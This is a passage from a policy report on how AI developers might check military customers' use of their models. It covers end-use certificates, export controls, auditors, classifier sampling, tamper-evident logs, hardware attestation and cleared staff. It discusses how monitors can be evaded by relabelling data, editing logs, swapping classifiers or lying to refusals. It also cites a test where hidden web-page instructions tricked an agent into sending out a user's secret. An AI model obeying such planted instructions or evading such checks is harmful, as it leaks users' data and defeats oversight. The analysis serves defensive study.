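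### Asking a foreign government and asking one's own

In an arms certificate, the buyer makes a promise to a state that can refuse the next license. US law also bars further sales to a partner that the president or Congress has found in substantial violation of its terms. Even with these powers, exporting states are often lenient with customers they want to keep. After Swedish anti-tank weapons sold to Venezuela were found with Colombian rebels in 2009, Sweden suspended all arms exports to Venezuela. After Swedish weapons sold to India were found with Myanmar's army in 2012, sales to India apparently continued. Bromley points out that India was the more important potential buyer, but also that it cooperated more with the investigation and its weapons had gone to another state rather than a rebel group.

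A developer that asks the Pentagon for a certificate has much less power than Sweden had over Venezuela. It cannot deny an export license, and if it refuses to sell, the Pentagon may turn to a competitor. It also cannot insist on sending inspectors to a military base in its own country.

Certificates probably suit foreign customers better than they suit the Pentagon. Foreign armed forces already sign them for American weapons, so a foreign ministry that made the same promises about a model would concede nothing new in principle. American officials also already have a legal route for following up violations. The US government has its own reasons to worry about what a foreign military does with an American model or whom it shares the model with, so the developer would not be the only one asking for these promises. The courts, inspectors general and congressional committees that can examine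 the Pentagon's conduct have far less power over another country's army.

The US government does not always support enforcement, though. It reportedly encouraged Croatia to supply arms to Jordan and to overlook Jordan's breach of its promises when the arms went on to Syrian rebels. Buyers can also switch to less demanding suppliers. Bromley mentions reports that the Emirates responded to the stricter Swiss rules by looking for less intrusive suppliers. India, however, kept buying American weapons while complaining loudly about American inspections. A developer with a clearly better model could probably get a customer to sign, but one whose customer could do nearly as well with a freely downloadable model would struggle. The leaked Nimbus terms suggest that a government with enough bargaining power can make the vendor give the promises instead.

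For domestic use, it might be more realistic for the command to give its certificate to the Pentagon's inspector general. The developer would receive only a notice that a valid certificate exists, and perhaps the list of task categories. But a false statement to an inspector general might have consequences that one to a supplier would not.

### What export controls cover for AI models

A government can use an export license to demand an end-use certificate only if the model needs a license, and many models probably don't. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that governments can control a model as "software" or as "technology". Software is controlled if it is on a control list, or if it was specially designed or modified to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Technology is controlled if it is "required" for a controlled item to reach the performance that makes the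 item sensitive.

A model trained to guide a particular missile would probably meet one of these tests. A general-purpose model that a foreign army uses to write reports, summarize intelligence and suggest targets might meet neither, since its developer did not build it for any controlled item. The controls also generally exempt software and technology in the public domain, which should include many models that anyone can download.

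"Catch-all" controls apply to items that are on no list if they are going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons program, or to a military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. They would not cover a model that a US ally wanted for ordinary military work.

The United States briefly planned to go further with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licenses to export the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most capable closed models. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Miller & Chevalier (2026) still described the rescission as "informal" in a review of developments through June 2026.

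Even a clear rule would be hard to enforce. A company can send a model abroad electronically, so no customs officer sees it. SIPRI expects authorities to need specialized audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. A foreign military command that uses a model through a cloud might never receive the model file.

SIPRI wants governments to state which uses of AI should trigger controls, such as fully autonomous weapons, and suggests extending military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and users. If the United States did this, it could require an end-use certificate as a condition of the export license and share a copy with the developer. Until then, a developer that wants a certificate from a foreign military will usually have to require one in the contract. None of these measures would address the Pentagon's own use in the United States, because no export takes place.

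### Private auditors instead of state inspectors

Grunewald proposes that Commerce let private firms do much of the checking for AI chips and the machines that make them. An importer would have to hire an accredited auditor, which might visit a data center, count the servers and open a few at random. Commerce would approve each auditor's plan and could penalize a firm that failed to carry it out. Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. At roughly $3,000 each, these inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price.

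The main advantage of having importers hire auditors is that the number of inspectors would grow with the market instead of with Commerce's budget. But because the importer chooses and pays the auditor, a firm that finds too many violations may lose clients. Accreditation and penalties would reduce this problem but not remove it. Government inspectors have conflicts of interest too. GAO found that potentially conflicting duties hampered Commerce's monitoring of firearms exports, since staff who promote American exports also carried out some of the checks.

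Private auditors could do part of this job well for AI models. An auditor could visit the data center that runs the model in the made-up case, confirm which version is there, and compare the list of accounts with the commands that have signed certificates. All three commands use the same network, so one visit might cover them all. Commerce could accredit auditors for foreign customers if it first required licenses for the models. For the Pentagon's own use, the Pentagon would have to clear the auditors and let them in, which would give it a lot of influence over who is chosen.

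Grunewald's low cost estimate does not apply to checks on how a model is used. The estimate depends on missing chips leaving empty racks, which an inspector can find in a brief visit. When a military command switches from using a model for logistics to using it for targeting, the servers do not change, so an auditor would have to read the analysts' prompts to notice. A private firm also has no more power than a state to enter a foreign base. Jordan turned away inspectors from the government that had sold it the weapons, and it could probably have refused an accounting firm even more easily.

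## Checking usage records without exposing secrets

An auditor can't tell whether a military command has switched from logistics to targeting without learning something about its classified prompts. Researchers have developed several tools, mostly in 2025 and 2026, that let an outsider check records while seeing little of their content. They have tested them mainly on commercial clouds and artificial workloads. There is public evidence of only one, the automated classifier, on a military network.

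### What an auditor could read

Prompts and outputs are the most informative records and the most secret. Metadata, such as which account sent a prompt and when, can show that a unit's traffic has jumped but not what the unit asked. A risk score reveals very little, but a reader cannot tell why it is high. A written summary of many prompts is easier to understand, but it may reveal a name or leave out a crucial prompt.

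Even the full text may not show whether a use broke the terms. Suppose an analyst gives the model twelve reports on a man's movements and asks where he usually is at noon. If an officer reads the answer as background for a briefing, the use is lawful and within the developer's terms. If software passes the answer to a drone that attacks without a person approving the target, the same prompt and answer are part of a prohibited use. *AI Identity* (2026) describes this as a basic limitation of audit trails, which can record what an AI system did but cannot verify that the intent was legitimate.

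An auditor therefore needs records of what happened around the prompt. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a log for AI agents that records eight things about each action, including what the model proposed, who approved it, what the software then did and which sources the model had used. In the drone example, the log would show either an officer's approval or no approval. It would not show whether the officer thought about the decision or clicked through a hundred approvals in an hour.

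Whether a limit can be checked also depends on its wording. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers rules that can be stated as measurable properties of models, data and code. "No output reaches a weapon without a signed approval" could be stated that way, but a ban on "mass surveillance" would first have to define the term.

### Who holds the records

There are four main ways to arrange the review, and each requires the developer to trust someone different.

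| Arrangement | What leaves the classified network | Whom the developer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Records stay with the customer | Nothing, or a statement that the customer found no breach | The command whose conduct is in question |
| The integrator reviews them | The integrator's findings | A company that earns money from the command |
| A cleared third party samples them | The number and type of breaches, after a security review | The auditor, and the customer to hand over every record |
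| Software releases only totals | Figures in a format agreed in advance | Whoever wrote and checked the software, the maker of the chips it runs on, and the customer to feed it every record |

Leaving the records with the customer exposes no secrets. It may work well against a rogue analyst, since the command also wants to catch them, but it is nearly useless if the commander ordered the breach. The integrator knows its own software best, but it still has a conflict of interest.

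A cleared auditor can ask the command where a dataset came from or what happened to an answer. Software that only counts cannot do this, but software can read all million prompts. The best arrangement is probably for software to pick out suspicious prompts and for a cleared person to investigate them on the customer's premises.

### Ten breaches in a million prompts

In the hypothetical case, ten of the month's million prompts break the terms. If a share *p* of all prompts are breaches, the chance of finding at least one in *n* random records is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The formula is accurate as long as the sample is a small part of the total. Here *p* is 0.00001, so an auditor who spends 250 hours reading 3,000 records, at five minutes each, has about a 3 percent chance of finding a breach.

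Random samples are much better at detecting widespread abuse. If there were 1,000 breaches instead of ten, the same 3,000 records would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Mass surveillance might well involve thousands of prompts, so a clean sample would provide some reassurance that it hadn't happened, but almost none about a handful of unlawful strikes.

A classifier can narrow the search. Suppose it flags 90 percent of breaches and 0.1 percent of other prompts. It would flag nine of the ten breaches and about 1,000 innocent prompts, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged prompts would be a breach. Even so, a reviewer who read 100 flagged prompts, picked at random, would have about a 60 percent chance of finding a breach, compared with 0.1 percent for 100 prompts picked at random from all the traffic.

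The number of cleared reviewers needed depends mostly on the false-alarm rate and how long each check takes. Five minutes might be enough to read a prompt, but finding out where the data came from and where the answer went could easily take half an hour. The table assumes each reviewer works 160 hours a month and the classifier catches nine breaches in every case.

| Innocent prompts wrongly flagged | Flags a month | Reviewers at 5 minutes each | Reviewers at 30 minutes each |
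|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 509 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,009 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.38% | 3,809 | 2.0 | 12 |
| 1% | 10,009 | 5.2 | 31 |

Employing three or four reviewers to cover three commands seems affordable. But at the 0.1 percent rate, a network with 100 million prompts a month would need more than 300 reviewers, and few people have the right clearances.

Commercial classifiers have reached the lower rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer system flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic, down from 0.38 percent for its predecessor. To save compute, it checks every exchange with a very lightweight program and sends only suspicious ones to a more accurate program. But this system screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which ordinary customers seldom discuss. Legitimate prompts on a military network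 are full of references to weapons, targets and intelligence about people, so developers shouldn't expect similar rates there.

Anthropic has also built a classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile and could not share everything it knew. The agency spent a year testing Claude, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed sharing. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on hundreds of invented prompts, because neither side could show the other its real data. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

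A perfect score on a small test doesn't rule out false alarms. If 300 of the prompts were harmless, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 1 percent, the worst case in the table. On real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic found that another tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The Pentagon could use the same method to help a developer build a classifier for its usage policy, by inventing examples of permitted and prohibited tasks that reveal no real operation.

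A classifier may also miss the same kind of breach repeatedly. For example, an analyst who labels American phone records as foreign might get past it every time. Auditors should therefore still read a random sample of prompts, chosen regardless of what the classifier flags.

### Releasing an alert instead of the text

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a commercial system the company has developed to review prompts without showing them to its staff. The customer's prompts and the model's answers stay on computers the customer controls, or on OpenAI's computers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Software examines related exchanges together. If it finds a risk, OpenAI learns only the category and severity, while the customer gets the full alert and can decide whether to share the text.

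OpenAI calls this Private Safety Processing and began testing it with business customers in summer 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts it with Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. OpenAI's announcement does not mention military networks.

Examining exchanges together helps detect misuse that is spread across several requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the example of requests that each look like ordinary research but add up to an attempted cyberattack. It also helps detect surveillance, such as a user looking up 50,000 people's addresses, when each lookup alone would look like routine office work.

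An alert that contains only a category and a severity reveals far less than a prompt, but a thousand timestamped false alarms a month could show when a command was busy and roughly what it was doing. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) lists this gradual leakage as an open problem with OpenAI's system. A military version could hold the alerts, let a cleared reviewer remove the false ones, and send the rest once a month.

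Customers also need a way to contest an alert. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team working on this kind of system, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

Other tools summarize many conversations at once. Anthropic's Clio, from 2024, uses a model to summarize conversations, sorts them into groups and describes only the groups. Two newer methods, Urania and PrivCert, add differential privacy, which introduces enough randomness that any one person's data barely affects the result. These tools could show a developer that a military command mostly uses its model to translate documents. They are poorly suited to finding ten breaches in a million prompts, because they protect secrets by hiding whatever is rare. Shiina and colleagues note that investigating rare failures or suspected abuse may require more context than overall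 patterns provide.

### Detecting a rewritten log

Every one of these checks fails if someone has edited the log. A command would have the strongest motive to do so after something had gone badly wrong. A tamper-evident log cannot prevent editing, but it makes editing detectable:

1. The software runs each record through a hash function, which turns it into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the record changes the fingerprint.
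2. Each new record includes the fingerprint of the one before, so an edit or deletion breaks the chain.
3. The software combines the fingerprints of a batch in pairs, then combines the results, until a single fingerprint stands for the whole batch.
4. It sends that fingerprint to someone outside the operator's control.

The last step is essential because an insider with full control of the log could rewrite every record and recalculate the whole chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) explains that only a fingerprint kept elsewhere would expose this.

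Combining fingerprints in pairs lets an auditor confirm that one record belongs to the log without seeing the others. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which the proof for a log of 80 million events was only 3 kilobytes. It also notes that the same technique already protects the certificates websites use to prove their identity.

The flight recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built also encrypts each record under its own key. An auditor who samples 3,000 prompts would get 3,000 keys and could not open the other 997,000 records. In tests on synthetic workloads, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and attempt to show different people different histories, with no false alarms. It added 512 bytes per event, or about half a gigabyte for a month of records in the made-up case.

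A fingerprint contains no readable content, so it could probably leave a classified network. But if one were published on a blockchain for every 100 events, as the researchers assumed when estimating their system's cost, anyone counting the fingerprints could see a surge in activity on a military network. Sending one a day regardless of traffic would hide such surges, and an inspector general and the developer could each keep a copy instead of publishing it.

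These logs do not prove that every prompt reached the recorder, and Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude that from their goals. Some records go missing by accident when a system is overloaded. Zhao, Hoang and Shoaib (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, reduced such losses to almost zero. Deliberate omission is a harder problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way for the operator of a computing cluster to prove that it ran no undeclared work, with international agreements in mind. A cruder check would be to compare the log with the cloud company's bills and require an explanation for any difference, such as a bill for a million requests when the log contains 950,000.

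No public source shows a military using logs of this kind to let a developer check its prompts.

### Proving which software ran

A customer could also leave the log intact but switch off the classifier or replace it with a more lenient one. Hardware attestation is designed to reveal this. A processor sets aside a protected area of memory that even the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read. When software starts there, the processor takes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The developer then compares this fingerprint with that of the version it approved.

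Microsoft already sells a service of this type. Its published policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the supporting software and the standing instructions, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) comes closest to the military problem, suggesting that chips could issue receipts showing that safeguards against certain uses, such as military ones, had been in place. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), an auditor's test and a company's model run together inside the protected area, and only the result and its proof come out. An auditor could in principle check a classified log the same way.

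The Pentagon would reasonably worry that the auditing software might itself leak secrets. Shiina and colleagues built a system that could help. Their software cannot send user data out until it has recorded the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log the user can inspect. In one demonstration, hidden instructions on a web page tricked an AI agent into sending out a user's secret, and the log recorded this even though the agent's answer did not mention it. The researchers ran the system on Microsoft's commercial cloud, where it made tasks 0.44 percent slower, and all 13,402 outgoing requests in their main test matched a record.

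Their users inspect the log afterwards, which would be too late for a classified network. A military version would have to hold each message until a security officer released it. That would give the customer another chance to suppress a finding, although the log could record the suppression.

Attestation proves which program ran, but somebody still has to read the program to check whether it does what its makers say. Attestation also relies on the chip's defenses, and the military may have physical control of the machines. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on the use of AI. The technology behind 15 of them is already in commercial production, but Ansari judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

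The Pentagon is that kind of operator, so these tools would probably fail if its leadership tried to deceive a developer. They are more promising against a unit that breaks rules the leadership wants to enforce. Ansari's more favorable ratings assume a cooperative operator, which the Pentagon might be in that case.

### OpenAI's safety stack

When OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks, it said it could "independently verify" that its red lines are not crossed by using its "safety stack", the classifiers and other safeguards it runs in the cloud. The red lines cover mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a copy of the model on the device itself, which a cloud-only agreement rules out.

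The announcement gives no error rates and does not explain who would read an alert. Some of the details may not have been settled yet. Days after the signing, OpenAI's head of national security policy, Connie LaRossa, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. The two sides had set aside three months to work out the technical safety mechanisms and other matters.

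Amodei attacked the safety layer in a memo to Anthropic's staff that soon leaked, writing that such approaches were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military settings. He argued that a model lacks information on whether a person will approve its answer before a weapon fires, or whether the data it is given describes Americans or foreigners. A user can often get around its refusals by lying about the data. Amodei also dismissed a classifier that Palantir had offered both companies, which he saw as a way to placate unhappy employees. The classifier was separate from the safety layer, and OpenAI does not work with Palantir on Pentagon business, according to a person with knowledge of its plans.

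Amodei's technical argument is right about any classifier that sees only the text, for the same reason that an auditor could not tell the briefing from the drone strike. His percentages, though, are obviously a guess. He was also attacking a rival that had just won a deal on terms he had refused, and he apologized for the memo within days (Fortune, 2026).

The argument is weaker against a system that can also link a prompt to an account and to that account's other prompts. OpenAI could plausibly notice someone running thousands of searches on people with American addresses. It would have much more trouble verifying that a person approved each strike, because approval happens in the customer's software or in a command post. Keeping the model in the cloud would not rule out its use in autonomous weapons either, since it could still choose targets for a weapon that has a network connection.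 For these weapons, "independently verify" therefore seems too strong unless the military shares its own records.

A safety stack that blocks requests also looks a lot like an operational veto. In a January memorandum, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads that phrase as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms, though she thinks OpenAI's safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in its agreement.

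A classifier that only records scores, like the one on Claude Gov, would avoid this conflict. The developer would mainly need to negotiate access to those scores, which Anthropic did not have.

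## Placing cleared developer staff in classified programs

A risk score is of little use until someone reads the prompt behind it, and on a classified network that person needs a security clearance. A developer could get clearances for its own employees and place them with the military customer. OpenAI has promised to do this, and its contract with the Pentagon provides for engineers on military sites. But a clearance only makes an employee eligible to see classified information. An officer can still refuse to show them a particular operation, and an employee who sees a breach may not be allowed to describe it to the company's leaders.

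### What a clearance permits

The US government clears people and companies separately. A personal clearance is a finding that someone is trustworthy enough to handle classified information up to a certain level, such as Secret or Top Secret. The employer also needs a facility clearance before its employees may see anything classified, according to the federal regulation *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR).

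A company cannot apply for a facility clearance without a sponsor, which must be a government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance. An integrator could therefore sponsor the developer whose model it uses. The company's senior manager and two security officials need personal clearances. The government can end the facility clearance once the company no longer needs access, so a developer that loses its classified contracts may also lose its eligibility for classified work.

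An employee with both clearances still cannot read classified information at will. The regulations in the eCFR also require a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need-to-know", meaning that whoever holds the information has decided that the person needs it for authorized government work. An engineer who maintains a translation tool has no right to read a targeting file on the same network. Checking compliance with a vendor's usage policy is not obviously government work, so an officer could refuse access even to a fully cleared employee of the developer. The developer's best response is to have the contract include compliance checks among the employee's tasks. That would not force the officer to grant access, but it would make a refusal harder to justify.

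Some information has further restrictions. Information about intelligence sources and methods is often designated "sensitive compartmented information", and the most closely held military projects are "special access programs". Each compartment or program has its own list of approved people, and an engineer could work in the same building as one of these programs without knowing it exists.

A clearance may give a developer little view of how its models are used. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees contractors that handle classified information, spent 18 months vetting Anthropic for its Top Secret facility clearance. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic still could not see prompts or risk scores. Checking how the military used Claude was apparently not part of the classified work the company could support.

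### How long clearances take

A developer that hires an engineer without a clearance can expect to wait about eight months before that person can see Top Secret material. Officials told an advisory committee in September 2026 that contractors' employees wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one, according to ClearanceJobs. Just over half of the Top Secret wait comes after the investigation, while other officials decide whether to grant the clearance.

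Some official figures show much shorter times because they leave out the slowest cases or part of the process. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives 60 days for Top Secret cases, but this covers only the investigation and excludes the slowest tenth of cases. The council's earlier *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* gives 205 days for the whole process across the government, also excluding the slowest tenth. All of these figures are somewhat uncertain, since GAO reported in December 2025 that many of the statistics officials use to oversee the process were inaccurate or incomplete.

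Getting approval for access to compartmented information can add to the delay. Industry members of NISPPAC, the advisory committee, complained in March that the military had left problems with these approvals unresolved for more than a year, according to the committee's minutes (NISPPAC, 2026). An Air Force pilot project had cut processing times by 60 to 80 percent, so much of the delay seems avoidable. The members also said that approval of a secure facility took 12 to 18 months. That wait matters a lot if the developer's staff are to review records at its own offices, but less if they work on a military base.

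A developer can save time by hiring people who already have clearances. The Performance Accountability Council reports that moving a cleared person to a new organization within the Pentagon's system takes about two days. But many of these people come from the armed forces, intelligence agencies or other contractors, so they may understand the customer better than the model, and some will hope to work for that customer again.

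### OpenAI's engineers and researchers

OpenAI promised in February 2026 that cleared engineers would be "helping the government", with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". (Alignment researchers study how to make models behave as their developers intend.) In discussions of autonomous weapons, a person "in the loop" usually has to approve an action before it happens. OpenAI probably does not mean this, because it would give the researchers a veto over operations.

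The announcement is unclear about the researchers' role. One passage says they will help improve OpenAI's systems over time, which is ordinary engineering. Others describe the presence of OpenAI staff as "additional assurance" against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which suggests that they will check how the military uses the model. The announcement doesn't specify how many researchers will take part, where they will be based, whether they can read prompts or to whom they would report a breach.

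Under the contract text dated February 27, the engineers will help government employees install and use the system, and the Pentagon can send them to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, according to The Intercept. These headquarters run US operations in a region, such as the Middle East, or in a field, such as cyberspace. An engineer there would be much more likely than one in San Francisco to see the model used in an operation. But the released text doesn't give these engineers the job of checking how the model is used. If anyone at OpenAI has that duty under the contract, it may be in the oversight section, which the government redacted.

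### Helping and checking

Having the same person build a command's software and audit its use of the model is appealing. An engineer who built the software knows where the model's answers go, which an auditor can't tell from the text alone. Analysts also talk more freely to a colleague who fixes their problems than to an inspector.

However, an embedded engineer depends on the people they are meant to check. The command decides which rooms and files the engineer may open, and it could end the posting by complaining. The developer may judge the engineer by whether the customer is happy and renews the contract. If an analyst misuses a tool that the engineer built, an engineer who reports the misuse also reports a flaw in their own work. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that developers' staff were far more closely integrated into the Pentagon's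 AI work than people had understood. She thought this cast doubt on the limits the companies had supposedly put in their contracts.

Embedded engineers also see only a small and unrepresentative part of the traffic. In the made-up case, a random sample of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly miss all ten breaches. An engineer who reads that many while fixing problems may be even less likely to find one, because analysts call engineers when the software fails and have no reason to call if it works normally during a breach.

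A better arrangement would let the engineers focus on helping and require them to refer anything suspicious to a colleague whose only job is checking. The command should know about this duty from the start. Some analysts will then be less frank with the engineers, which could make the engineers less useful, but a command that learned of the duty only after an engineer had reported something would probably remove them.

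### An engineer sees a suspected breach

Suppose an engineer at the second command is investigating why the software has slowed down. The cause is a job that runs 50,000 names through the model, together with location data the government bought. All the people have American addresses, and the developer's terms ban mass surveillance of Americans.

The engineer doesn't know whether this is a breach. There might be a court order in a program the engineer can't access, or the names might be invented for an exercise. Copying the prompts as evidence would be a serious mistake. eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* requires contractors to look for signs that an employee may be an insider threat, and someone who collects classified files unrelated to their task fits that description well. It would be safer to note the time and the job's reference number on the classified system and ask the company's security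 officer, in general terms, how to make a report.

The main laws protecting contractors' employees who report wrongdoing are section 4701 of Title 10 of the US Code, which covers defense contractors and subcontractors, and section 3234 of Title 50, which covers contractors of intelligence agencies such as the NSA. Neither law permits employees to disclose classified information to anyone not authorized to receive it.

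| Recipient | What the engineer may tell them | Protection from reprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared superior | Everything, over a secure channel, if the superior also has a need-to-know | Section 4701, if the superior is responsible for dealing with misconduct |
| Uncleared chief executive | Unclassified facts only, ideally in words a security officer has approved | Section 4701 on the same condition, but not for revealing secrets |
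| Inspector general | Everything, over a channel approved for that classification | Section 4701, or section 3234 for intelligence work |
| Congress | Everything, through secure procedures, to members and staff authorized to receive it | Section 4701, or section 3234 for reports to the intelligence committees |
| The public | Unclassified facts, subject to any confidentiality agreement or security review | Neither law covers telling the press |

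The senior manager responsible for classified work is the natural recipient inside the company. The regulations require this person to have a clearance and to "remain fully informed" of the facility's classified operations. But a military command could argue that its operations are not the developer's and the manager has no need to know about them.

The chief executive may be in a worse position if they lack a clearance. A company can formally exclude some executives and directors from classified information if it declares that they cannot adversely affect its classified work. That declaration would be awkward for someone who decides whether to keep supplying the model, so the chief executive of a developer with large classified contracts should probably get a clearance. Without one, the chief executive may hear from the engineer only that there is a concern and that the right officials know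 about it. Even this could reveal too much if people know that the engineer works at a command with only one operation under way.

An inspector general can find out things the engineer cannot, such as whether a court order exists. Reporting to one makes it more likely that the government learns about a violation, but the developer may never hear the result.

Going to Congress is slower where intelligence agencies are involved. Under a 1998 law, an employee of a contractor to the NSA or a similar Pentagon agency who wants to take an "urgent concern" to Congress can first give it to the Pentagon's inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee can still approach the committees, but must follow the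 agency's instructions for doing so securely. The law excludes differences of opinion about public policy, so an engineer who thinks the surveillance is lawful but wrong would have trouble using it.

Telling the public about the 50,000 names could be a crime, even if the search itself was illegal. Officials may not lawfully classify information to hide a violation of the law, but an employee who suspects they have done so cannot declassify it alone.

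### Gaps in the protection

The most important gap for developers is that section 4701 protects only reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, including gross mismanagement of a defense contract, an abuse of authority or violation of law related to one, and a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A use can break a developer's terms without being any of these. A contract like OpenAI's largely restates existing law, so a breach is more likely to be illegal and an employee who reports it is more likely to be protected. Anthropic's stricter limits would have covered more uses, but an employee who reported a breach might have had less protection.

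Section 4701 also does not cover reports about intelligence agencies by employees of those agencies' contractors. Section 3234 partly fills this gap, but it relies on enforcement within the executive branch, whereas an employee covered by section 4701 can eventually go to court. An engineer at a command that shares data with the NSA might need a lawyer to work out which law applies. Section 4701 may not fully cover other transaction agreements, which are not ordinary procurement contracts. A developer could avoid that doubt by writing equivalent protection into the agreement.

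The Pentagon may be able to remove the engineer without breaking either of two laws against retaliation. Section 4701 forbids a contractor to punish an employee even at an official's request, but makes an exception for a lawful order that leaves the contractor no choice. Another law forbids officials to withdraw a clearance in retaliation for a lawful report. But if a command decides that the engineer's project is over, the engineer's need-to-know ends too, and retaliation would be hard to prove. The developer should at least promise the engineer an equivalent job elsewhere.

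Federal agencies also run hotlines that contractors' employees can use "without fear of reprisal". The regulation describes these mainly as a way to report security problems, such as mishandled secrets, so they are a poor substitute for a channel designed for reporting misuse of a model.

The developer has its own reason to discourage reports. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) counts 815 security violations at cleared contractors in fiscal year 2025. Most involved classified information ending up on an unclassified system, as would happen if the engineer emailed the chief executive about the 50,000 names. If a contractor cannot protect secrets adequately, the government can suspend its eligibility for new classified contracts and eventually revoke its clearance. A cautious company might therefore tell its staff to say nothing, but training them on whom to tell, and how, would protect its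 clearance just as well.

### Who should do the checking

OpenAI has publicly committed to placing cleared engineers and researchers with the Pentagon. Nobody appears to have proposed the other three designs in the table specifically as a way for a developer to check military use of its model, though all three have close equivalents in other industries.

| Design | What they would see | Main advantage | Main weakness |
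|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded engineers | Whatever they come across while helping users | They understand the software | They depend on the users they would report |
| Cleared compliance officer | Flagged prompts and a random sample | Checking is the whole job | The developer pays the officer and wants to keep the customer |
| Cleared board committee | Reports from the compliance officer | It can influence the company's decisions | It hears only what others bring to it |
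| Cleared outside reviewer | The records both sides agree to show | Neither side employs the reviewer | The reviewer may know little about the model |

The compliance officer would probably find the most breaches, because a classifier could pick out which prompts to read. The contract would have to provide for the officer's access to every program in which the commands use the model. To reduce the conflict of interest, the officer should report to the board instead of the sales department, and should not receive a bonus tied to military revenue. A second officer would also be useful, since a single vacancy could otherwise stop the checks for eight months.

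The officer then needs someone in the company to report to. If only some directors have clearances, they could form a committee to hear the classified details and give the rest of the board an unclassified conclusion, such as "we are satisfied" or "we are not satisfied and have referred the matter". The other directors would have to act on that conclusion without knowing the reasons for it. They might find this uncomfortable, but some defense contractors already work this way.

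### Security committees at foreign-owned contractors

The Pentagon worries that a foreign owner could use its power over an American contractor to obtain secrets or disrupt classified work. The contractor can still get a facility clearance if it accepts measures that limit the owner's influence. Under one common arrangement, the owner has a representative on the board who has a say in the business but cannot see classified information, according to the US Army's *FOCI Mitigation Instruments* (FOCI stands for foreign ownership, control or influence). A permanent committee of cleared directors, called the government security committee, oversees the classified work.

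Some of these directors come from outside the company. They must be US citizens with no previous involvement with the company or its owner, and the government vets them, according to ISI, a firm that advises defense contractors. The committee's chair must also approve the company's security officer. Brower and Capito (2025) point out in *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* that the outside directors have real independence. A company may struggle to remove one who causes trouble, and the director may complain to the government that the owner is exercising improper control.

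A developer could copy much of this structure. The directors on its committee could be hard for management to dismiss, and the committee could have a say in who becomes the compliance officer. The precedent also shows that a board can function when some directors know things they may not tell the others.

A government security committee, however, protects the government from the company's owner. GAO explains that it makes sure the company protects classified and export-controlled information, and that someone promptly investigates violations and reports them to the authorities. A developer's committee would instead check the government on the company's behalf, and the Pentagon has no obvious reason to require that or to give the committee the information it would need. The Pentagon would probably also want to vet the directors, as it does at foreign-owned contractors, and could favor people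 who were unlikely to object.

In May 2026 the Pentagon proposed a rule that would make many contractors and subcontractors disclose who owns them and whether they are under foreign influence (Federal Register, 2026). If a developer had to set up a security committee as a result, it could ask the Pentagon to let the committee's directors receive reports on military use of its model. The directors would already have clearances, but they would still need permission to see the reports.

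### An outside reviewer

If the Pentagon will not show its records to anyone on the developer's payroll, a cleared outsider may be the only possible reviewer. A retired judge or former inspector general might suit both sides, helped by a technical assistant who understands language models. The developer and the Pentagon could each propose candidates and agree on one. A fixed term of perhaps three years would keep either side from dismissing the reviewer over an unwelcome finding.

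The reviewer would have the same need-to-know problem as the developer's staff, so the contract should name the programs and records the review covers. It should also specify what the reviewer may tell the developer. In the case of the 50,000 names, the reviewer might find a valid court order and tell the developer only that the search complied with the terms. The developer would have to accept that finding without seeing the order, but it would be relying on someone the command could not dismiss.

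## Publishing aggregate figures on military use

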